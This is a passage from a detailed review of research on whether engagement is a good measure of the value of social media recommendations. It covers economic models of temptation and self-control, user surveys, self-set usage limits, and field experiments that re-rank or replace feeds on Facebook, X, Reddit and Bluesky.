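Minimising moreishness can also leave users worse off, because gripping content is often better content. Suppose that $\bar v = 2+0.4p$. The user's value then peaks at 11 when $p=0.5$, compared with 10 when $p=0$. Sessions keep getting longer until $p$ is about 0.93, where they reach nearly 24 items and the user's value has fallen to zero.

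Even without urges, engagement can mislead if content takes longer to give people less. With $p=0$, five items worth 2 each give a net value of 5, while twenty items worth 1.2 each give only 4. A long series of instructional videos has this effect when a short one would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than other available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and lower value per item. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising engagement does little harm.

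The model treats the judgement of the deliberate process as the user's real interest, which someone who enjoys frivolous entertainment might dispute. It also leaves out habit and assumes that people can predict how much value they will get from opening the app.

### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look at which item people choose. They give each item an enrichment $u$, its real worth to a particular user, and a temptation $v$, its immediate pull on that user. People choose the item with the highest choice score and rate it afterwards according to a feedback score:

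$$\text{choice}=\lambda_C u+(1-\lambda_C)v,\qquad \text{feedback}=\lambda_F u+(1-\lambda_F)v$$

The crucial assumption is that $\lambda_F>\lambda_C$, meaning that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they pick it. This difference makes it possible to separate enrichment from temptation. For example, if $\lambda_C$ is 0.25 and $\lambda_F$ is 0.75, and the sensational article B has a choice score of 7 and a feedback score of 5, solving the two equations gives it an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8. If article A's scores are 5 and 7, its enrichment is 8 and its temptation is 4.

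The answer depends on the weights, which the platform has to estimate from the same data. If the platform assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment, it would estimate B's enrichment at 5 and A's at 7, which would halve the difference between them.

Even a platform that knew every item's enrichment shouldn't always recommend the most enriching one, because the user may ignore it. One of the researchers ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it four months later, unwatched. The platform should judge a recommendation by what people end up doing, which depends on what else they could be doing. In an example adapted from the paper, with invented numbers, two people are each choosing between a recommended video and an alternative with a choice score of 5. One person's alternative is gambling online, which has an enrichment of 0, and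 the other's is revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 10.

| Recommended video | Enrichment | Choice score | Result for the gambler | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 4 | Gambles: 0 | Revises: 10 |
| Popular science | 6 | 6 | Watches: 6 | Watches: 6 |
| Cats | 2 | 8 | Watches: 2 | Watches: 2 |

Popular science is the best recommendation for the gambler, and the lecture is best for the student precisely because the student won't watch it. A platform usually can't see what people would otherwise be doing, so Anwar and colleagues suggest asking users in short surveys.

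In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, a recommender built on this principle gave users more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. Ranking by clicks even beat ranking by ratings when the alternatives to the platform were poor, because it kept people away from those alternatives. The researchers also used real ratings from MovieLens, but the site's data don't show which films it recommended, so they simulated the choices. They assumed that temptation has no effect on MovieLens ratings. These tests show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it is still an open question whether they do.

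### Losses without temptation

Engagement can also be a poor guide to value when users have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the option they will value most, which may be to leave. The platform shows two items at a time, each either popular or niche.

Suppose everybody values popular items at 1 on average, while 1% of users value a niche genre at 99 and the rest value it at −1. A user offered two popular items takes one about 84% of the time, while a fan offered the niche genre takes it almost every time. Discovering a fan therefore raises that person's engagement by only 16 percentage points, but raises the value of each visit from about 1.9 to 99. Averaged over all users, engagement rises by 0.16 percentage points and value by nearly 1, which is more than half of the value the popular items provide. A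 platform that measures only whether users take an item has almost no reason to look for fans.

Besbes and colleagues compare two recommendation policies. One always shows two popular items, which maximises engagement when fans of niche items are rare enough. The other shows one popular and one niche item until a user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan of niche items. If the platform gives no weight to the future, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises value to users by 29.3%. If it gives tomorrow 99% as much weight as today, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises value by 53.4%.

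Almost all of that gain goes to a tiny minority who love the niche genre very much, and everyone else does slightly worse while the platform finds out who they are. In simulations with less extreme tastes, engagement and value conflicted mainly when fans were rare. The model also has only two kinds of content, and its users never get bored. Still, better self-control wouldn't fix the loss it describes, since these users need recommendations they have never received.

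### Asking about single items

Platforms can find out whether people valued a post by asking them. They show a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" to a small random sample of users, then train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Likes and complaints come disproportionately from a small group of active users, so even a small random sample has an advantage over them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that five of the seven platforms at its workshop already used surveys like this. By contrast, X's May 2026 code makes fifteen predictions, and none of them predicts a survey answer.

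The predictions are weak. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict. Accuracy also varied by topic, so a model might do well on cats and badly on politics. Even so, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

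The wording of a survey question has a large effect on the answers. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On a five-point scale, most answers are 4 or 5, so YouTube tried options that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms also try different wordings until the answers agree with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. Choosing a question this way may be sensible, but the answers then can't independently confirm those measures.

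Surveys about single items can also miss problems with a whole session. Someone might honestly say that each of twenty videos was worth watching and still regret watching all twenty. Some platforms therefore ask users about their last session when they start the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing these answers with session length. If satisfaction rises with length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish (hard to stop consuming).

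The effects of a ranking change rarely show up in answers to broader questions about well-being or life satisfaction. The workshop's participants estimated that typical effects on such measures are below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting 0.01 takes about 157,000. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to assess a major ranking change and found no difference in well-being between those who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. An average like this can hide a larger effect on a few people, such as those with eating disorders whose feeds fill with diet videos.

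### Rare signals as an anchor

A platform can learn what users value without asking them, by looking for behaviour whose meaning is fairly clear. Milli and colleagues call such behaviour an anchor and use it to interpret users' other behaviour. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button on notifications about tweets, and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

The researchers assumed that people valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. As an example with invented numbers, suppose people open 2% of the random notifications and 5% of the chosen ones. Out of a million chosen notifications, they open 50,000. Under the researchers' assumption, half a million of the chosen notifications have no value. If people open those at the same 2% rate as the random ones, they account for 10,000 of the 50,000 opened.

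Now suppose people press "See less often" on 2,000 of the notifications they have opened. By assumption, all 2,000 presses fall on the 10,000 without value, so people press the button on 20% of those. This gives the researchers a yardstick for any other behaviour $b$ that follows opening:

$$P(\text{not valued}\mid b)=\frac{P(\text{press}\mid b)}{P(\text{press}\mid \text{opened, not valued})}$$

If people reply to 1,000 tweets and also press the button on 20 of them, the share of those notifications they didn't value is 2%/20%, or 10%. There is therefore a 90% chance that a person who replied valued the notification. The calculation works only if people press the button at different rates on notifications they value and ones they don't, because otherwise the presses would carry no information. The 20% rate must also hold whatever else people did after opening the notification, so the calculation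 fails if those who reply in anger are especially likely to press the button.

Milli and colleagues learned how much such assumptions matter when their early models gave absurd results. People often open a notification to judge it before they press the button. Suppose there are another 3,000 presses on unopened notifications. An analyst who ignored the role of opening would divide all 5,000 presses by the 500,000 notifications without value and get a press rate of 1%. But the press rate among opened notifications is 4%, and dividing that by 1% would imply that 400% of them had no value. The simplest model they tried gave impossible results of this kind for nearly every behaviour.

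The model's results made more sense once it allowed for opening. Based on three days of data from millions of users, it estimated the probability of value at 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video, 0.84 after following a link, 0.93 after a reply and 0.95 after lingering for more than 12 seconds. Its estimates also reflected combinations of behaviours that a weighted sum would miss. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value when a notification had brought the person there (0.91), but weak evidence when the person had already been in the app (0.64).

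These probabilities depend on the assumed shares of zero and a half, so their order is more informative than their size. The researchers checked that the results were plausible, but did not compare them with what users said they valued. They also warn that choosing an anchor requires research into why people use it. For example, people sometimes use likes to save tweets for later or to end a conversation, and some users report posts to hurt an opponent.

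Someone who can't stop watching a series of videos is also unlikely to press "See less often" partway through, so an anchor based on complaints may classify the most tempting content as valuable.

Rare signals can still be useful. Negative reactions on Facebook are only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. Facebook used "lightweight" negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict dislikes. When it included those predictions in its ranking, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

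### Limits people set on themselves

People who ask for their use to be restricted tomorrow give something up, which indicates that they expect to use too much. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, based an experiment on this idea. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

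The researchers gave a random group the option of setting daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override it on the spot. There was no reward for setting limits, but 78% of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than people without the option, a 16% reduction. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Their willingness to pay to restrict their own use suggests that they didn't want some of the time they spent on the apps.

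A separate random assignment tested for habit. For three weeks, one group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others. Using the apps less made it easier to keep using them less, since the group's use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the next three.

To estimate the total effect of weak self-control, Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model. The limits directly reduced use by 22 minutes a day, but use also strengthens the habit, which increases later use. In the model, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment, while the 48-minute figure also depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds.

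People vary widely around this average. In a follow-up, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

There are several reasons for caution. The participants chose to join a study about phone use, and the surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their own ideal, so limits hidden in a settings menu would probably have had less effect. The experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms. Being in the limits group improved self-reported well-being by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be chance, and the payments improved it by 0.09. The gain came mainly from better concentration, with no clear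 change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

Limits also reveal only the problems people know they have. Participants without the treatments used the apps 6.1 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of about 4%. This small error lends some support to the forecasting assumption in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, at least for adults. And a limit applies to a whole app, so it can't show whether the recommender, messages from friends or boredom is responsible for the problem.

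Varying how easily people can override a limit could help separate urges from considered choices. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants limits that they could override immediately, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. If temptation passes quickly, a two-minute wait should be nearly as effective as a complete block, while still letting people through when they have a good reason. Kleinberg and colleagues propose a similar test that inserts a pause in the feed to give users a chance to reflect. If many people leave at that point, urges were probably keeping them there.

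### Coming back

Return visits the next day or the next month are a better sign of value than how long people stay, because people decide to open the app before the urges start. Suppose users in the earlier example differ in what else they could be doing, with $W$ spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. When $p$ is 0.5, about 88% of users find the app worth opening, and they view 11 items each. When $p$ is 0.9, only 37% do, but they view 19 items each. A team that looked only at active users would see viewing per person rise sharply, even though total viewing had fallen by more than a quarter.

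Some platforms have seen short-term gains in engagement reverse, but too late for a two-week test to detect. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a holdout group.

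However, a user's return shows only that a visit seems better than the alternative. In the first table, the user comes back whether the session is worth 9 or 1. People also come back out of habit, as the payments in the addiction experiment suggest, or because all their friends are there. Someone who has found a flat or a partner may stop using the app that helped, which looks the same in the data as giving up on it.

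### Putting a price on leaving

Economists often measure the value of a free service by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. By this measure, individual social media platforms appear to be worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to Americans. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from weak self-control at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across all American users. Both estimates can be right, because people can benefit a lot from a platform and still use it too much.

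The amount someone would have to be paid to quit a service alone doesn't measure what the service is worth to them if part of that amount makes up for being the only one who left. A student might want $50 to give up TikTok while her friends stay on it, but pay $10 for all of them to give it up together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students, whose answers had real financial consequences. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use, both platforms made the students worse off on average.

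People are in a "product market trap" when they feel pressure to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) uses this term in summarizing an experiment with more than 1,000 students. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that users valued TikTok 33% more, and Instagram 24% more, when their peers were on it. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, which describes the 2024 version of the research, 57% of the students preferred a world without TikTok and 58% one without Instagram. Users would have paid an average of $24 to get rid of TikTok and $6 to get rid of Instagram.

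This is strong evidence against treating use as proof of value, but it concerns the existence of whole platforms. A student may want TikTok gone because it distracts her friends at dinner, which has little to do with how it ranks videos. The participants were also at an age when missing out is especially hard. To measure a recommender's value, an experiment would have to offer people money to switch to a different feed on the same platform, and compare how much they ask for when they switch alone with how much they ask for when their friends switch too.

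The price people demand to give up an app can also reflect temptation. Someone who badly wants to check it may demand a lot of money to give it up tonight, but much less to give it up next month. Asking about both dates would help show how much of the price reflects temptation.

### The case against asking people

Defenders of engagement data could object that many of these measures depend on what people say, while clicks record what they did. Few people answer surveys, and those who do may not be representative. Suppose half of users welcome a post, and those who do are three times as likely to answer a survey about it. The survey will then show 75% approval. If a better ranking raised the true figure to 60%, the survey would show 82%, so it would still correctly show an improvement. But it could show the wrong ranking as better if the new ranking also changed who answers, for example by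 driving the most annoyed users off the platform.

People also give answers that flatter them. The researcher who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* presumably intended to watch it, but a service that kept sending four-hour classics would not have served that customer well. In the terms of Anwar and colleagues, even ratings partly reflect temptation, and people stating their plans may not consider how tired they will be by the evening.

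Asking users what they want doesn't avoid the effects of presentation either. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two versions of a setting that hides the number of likes. Only 0.72% of people chose to hide the counts when they were visible by default, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure shows how many people would prefer to hide the counts if they thought about it. Most users never touch such controls, and on most platforms only a few percent use any ranking control other than following accounts.

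The best reply is that the measures go wrong for different reasons, so they can correct one another. Suppose four measures each have a correlation of 0.5 with true value. If their errors are unrelated, the measures will have a correlation of 0.25 with one another, and their average will have a correlation of 0.76 with value. If they share the same errors, so that they have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, averaging all four gets only to 0.54. In general, for $k$ measures that correlate at $r$ with value and at $\rho$ with one another, the average correlates with value at

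$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

Combining a survey, a self-set limit, a price and a record of who returned could therefore add much more than using four differently worded surveys. In the addiction experiment, people who set tighter limits also tended to value the payments as an incentive, report more symptoms of addiction and say they wanted to cut down. This agreement is encouraging, but all of these measures depend partly on how people see themselves, so a shared error could produce some of it.

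A platform doesn't need to collect all this from everybody. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small amount of survey data to find out where engagement is a reliable guide to value. If changes that lengthen sessions improve people's survey answers about science videos but worsen their answers about celebrity gossip, the platform can keep ranking science videos by viewing time and give viewing time less weight for gossip.

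## Field experiments that replace engagement-based ranking

A platform can test a different ranking by turning it on for some of its users. Outside researchers usually can't, so some rewrite the feed inside the user's browser, some pay people to change a setting, and some build their own feeds on a network that allows it. They also survey participants to check whether people are happier with a feed they spend less time on.

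### Rewriting a feed in the browser

When someone opens X on a laptop, the page loads a ranked batch of posts from X's servers. A browser extension, a program the user adds to the browser, can intercept these posts before the page displays them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used an extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. It requested several dozen posts as soon as the page loaded and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server reordered the posts, removed some or added others, then returned the new list for the page to display. Facebook releases posts in small batches, so the extension fetched ten posts there first and then 35 more, to avoid long waits.

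The control group installed the same extension, which also sent the posts in their feeds to the server, but the server returned them unchanged. Every feed came back after a fixed half second, so loading time couldn't affect one group more than another or reveal which group a participant was in. All participants used the platforms' own rankings for at least two weeks before any feeds were changed, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person.

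That waiting period also helps with the problem of dropout. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The new rankings hadn't started by then, so they can't have caused people to leave in that first week. Later dropout is more of a concern. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between those who stayed and those who left, but they could compare only the traits they had recorded.

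The extension works only in a desktop browser, while most social media use happens on phones. The study therefore accepted only people who reported doing at least 30% of theirs on a desktop computer. If effects grow in proportion to how much of a person's feed changes, changing all of it would have at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times the measured effect. (That proportion is a guess, and the effect could easily level off sooner.)

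An extension also doesn't change writers' incentives. A politician whose angriest posts reach a few thousand fewer people has no reason to write calmer ones, but might if a whole platform stopped rewarding angry posts. Most of the posts the extension can choose from are ones the platform has already ranked highly, so a feed built on other principles from the start might contain quite different posts.

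### What Twitter's ranking selected

An extension can also collect a feed without changing it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues used one to audit Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

The extension saved the first ten tweets of each participant's engagement-based timeline, covering the page so that the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from accounts that the participant followed. They left out advertisements and shuffled the two sets together. For each tweet, participants said what the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

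Comparing the ranked timeline with the newest tweets controls for whom people follow, since someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in both. But people may also prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow, and have no way to ask Twitter for them. If the ranking only serves that preference, people should say they want the tweets it selects more than the newest ones.

The table shows how Twitter's selection differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations:

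| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If anger scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from Twitter's selection was angrier than a random one from the other list about 63% of the time. Twitter's selection was also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents (0.24 each). It made readers feel worse about the other party (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). The researchers had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether users come back. Readers felt a little happier (0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

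Twitter's own tests had found that its ranking kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did. Yet people said they wanted the ranked tweets barely more than the newest ones, and they wanted the ranked political tweets less. The gap between engagement and stated preference was mostly on politics.

The survey made participants consider every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Misreading by partisan participants probably doesn't explain the results, because the pattern was similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets instead.

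### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a third timeline. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, and contained less hostility between the parties.

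However, nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a timeline has two tweets from the reader's party attacking the other party, and two from the other party attacking the reader's. If the reader rejects the second pair, the number of hostile tweets halves, and all those left attack the other party. The real lists changed similarly. They had fewer tweets from the other party, about as many attacks on it as before, and no clearly different effect on how readers felt about either side.

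Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility also removed many of the attacks on the other party, and didn't increase the share of tweets from the reader's own side. With only three possible scores there are many ties, so the tie-breaking rule determines much of the list. But a list with this rule no longer follows users' stated preferences alone, because it also reflects somebody else's decision that they should see less hostility.

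Nobody used any of these lists as a feed, and half the tweets in the pool came from Twitter's engagement ranking. People might welcome civil posts from the other party if the pool had more of them.

### Five rankings for six months

Stray and colleagues tested five new rankings in actual use. From September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the American presidential election, they randomly assigned 9,386 participants to one of the rankings or a control group. Three rankings came from a competition judged by experts. The researchers chose the other two, which use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for the project.

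| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defy expectations | Not significant |
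| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news outlets on topics that interest the user | −0.044 |

Polarisation here is affective polarisation, meaning how much more people like their own party than the other one. The researchers measured it by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends in each.

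Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Assuming a bell curve, as before, a random person with a new ranking would be less polarised than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time. The gap in warmth between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. This drop looks larger when compared with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year.

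The fall in polarisation is statistically significant at the 5% level, but polarisation was one of ten primary outcomes, and the result would probably fail a strict correction for multiple testing. All five estimates point in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't independent because they share a control group. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

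The new rankings cut active time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but raised it on X by 19 seconds. If a platform's ranking already maximizes active time, any change should reduce it. X's ranking evidently didn't maximize it, at least among these desktop users, which fits X's published formula, since that formula doesn't directly optimize for time spent. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always have to give up engagement to get a socially better feed.

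People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. Most of this came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064), which both added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. News can also be depressing. The version that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation by almost as much as Add News without a significant drop in the index. A ranking can therefore improve something that matters to society while being slightly worse for its users. The index combines all three platforms, so we can't tell from it whether people enjoyed X less while spending more time there.

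### Removing hostile posts

Stray's team built on an extension by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, who describe their experiment on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), later published in *Science*. For about a week, software identified posts expressing any of eight kinds of anti-democratic attitude or partisan hostility and moved them up or down in participants' own feeds. Stray and colleagues put the resulting change in polarisation at 2.1 points on the 100-point scale, somewhat more than their own rankings produced in months. Milli and colleagues add that moving hostile posts down didn't make people like or share fewer posts.

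Another extension, by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and two colleagues, hid toxic posts altogether, and this did reduce engagement. Jiménez-Durán describes the experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed the extension for six weeks. For a random subset of them, it hid every post or comment that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

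People whose toxic posts were hidden from their feeds spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook, and saw and clicked fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They made up some of the lost time on other sites, such as Reddit, and their own posts became less toxic. The platforms kept selecting as much toxic content for them as before, so retraining doesn't explain the results. However, the extension didn't replace the posts it hid, so having fewer posts to see may account for part of the fall in engagement.

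The researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to test whether toxic posts made them worse off. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. To measure how unpleasant people found the posts, the researchers also asked how much they would want to be paid to read similar ones in future. The results were mixed. Only some toxic posts made people worse off, so people who click on an argument out of curiosity don't always regret it.

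### Switching to a chronological feed

The largest companies have also let academics test a much simpler change, a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, reports an experiment run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. The researchers moved a random subset of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months.

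These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more from politically moderate friends, but political content rose by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%. Their polarisation and other political attitudes didn't change detectably. A companion paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reports an experiment in which Meta reduced content from sources that shared users' politics by about a third for part of a sample of 23,377 users. This also had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes studied.

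In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that turning a feed's ranking off might not undo the effects of turning it on. They could test both changes because X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which was the default.

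Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their well-being, party loyalty and affective polarisation didn't change detectably.

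Switching away from the ranked feed changed none of these opinions. Three times as many people had started on the ranked feed as in the other group, so the experiment could have detected a reversal half as large as the other group's shift.

The researchers attribute this to people continuing to follow accounts that the ranking introduced to them. X's ranked feed showed more posts by political activists, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched the ranking off still saw posts from the accounts they had already followed. But those who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control. Participants also knew which feed they had, unlike in the extension experiments.

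X's ranking still seems to favor right-leaning content. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found right-leaning content 23.3% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, with no significant difference for left-leaning content.

Researchers can control the ranking completely on Bluesky because the network lets outsiders supply their own feeds. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed. The diversified feed showed fewer posts from people who post constantly, fewer toxic posts and more constructive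 ones.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People using it came to believe that others in their network were more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. Yet they didn't post, like or share significantly more or less than the other groups. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the same feeds might have different effects elsewhere.

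### Arguing in the replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines why X's ranking promotes posts at odds with users' values. This is the study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI summarised. In September and October 2024, an extension collected participants' ranked feeds and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model then scored how far each post expressed each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security.

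The researchers compared the order of each person's values with the order of values in the posts, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match and −1 when they are reversed. Posts from accounts people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with their values. The values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, although the figure for Republicans was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

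A correlation of −0.15 means that the ranking tends to favour posts that fit people's values less well. But the pool it ranks fitted those values fairly well to begin with, so the posts people see may still suit them on balance.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the tilt. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and for Democrats' replies the correlation was −0.07. X's 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like. If someone argues with a post, the software may predict more replies to similar posts and show that person more of those posts, which leads to more arguments.

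The evidence for this loop is thin. The study didn't randomise anything, and its data on individual engagement consist of 961 actions by 149 participants. Only 6.8% of engagement was replies, which would be about 65 replies. The difference between the parties could also arise if X has more right-wing content or if Democrats are more willing to argue with opponents. Epstein and colleagues say that testing the loop will require a larger experiment.

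X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, accepted part of this account but said it was out of date. In an August 18, 2026 post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. X had therefore given the reply prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" the previous month, and he said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

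If the boost multiplies the reply part of the score, a friend's post with a 1% chance of a reply now gains as much from that part as a stranger's post with a 15% chance. This should help people who argue mainly with strangers. But Epstein and colleagues measured the tilt among posts from accounts people already followed, where the boost might do less. Bier gave no data with his claim, and in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the writer said his own feed suggested otherwise. The 2024 results still show what a heavy weight on replies can do, but they may not describe X's feed since July 2026.

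### Why the results differ

Most of these experiments measured engagement along with some report from users, but the reports were of different things:

| Comparison | Engagement | What users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's ranking or newest tweets | Higher with Twitter's ranking, in company tests | Wanted its tweets slightly more, but its political tweets less |
| Five new rankings or the platforms' own | Lower on Facebook and Reddit, higher on X | Slightly worse experiences with the new rankings |
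| Toxic posts hidden or left in | Lower when hidden | Mixed, in a separate survey |
| X's ranked feed or its chronological one | Higher after switching to the ranked feed | No clear difference in well-being |
| Bluesky's engagement-based feed or the diversified one | No significant difference in posting, liking or sharing | Enjoyed the diversified feed more after the election |

Only the Twitter audit clearly found people engaging more with a selection they want less, and only for political tweets. On Bluesky, people preferred one feed but behaved much the same on both. With the five new rankings on Facebook and Reddit, people spent less time on the platforms and also reported a worse experience, so there is no sign that they had been spending time there against their better judgement. The best-known results of the Meta experiment concern political attitudes. A feed can serve people badly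 without changing those attitudes, so these results do not establish that ranking does little harm, although the experiment is often cited as evidence for this.

Some of the differences in results are due to the platform. The clearest evidence is the experiment by Stray and colleagues, in which the same set of rankings had opposite effects on time spent on Facebook and X. Findings from X may therefore not apply to Facebook, and Bier's account suggests they may not apply to X for long either.

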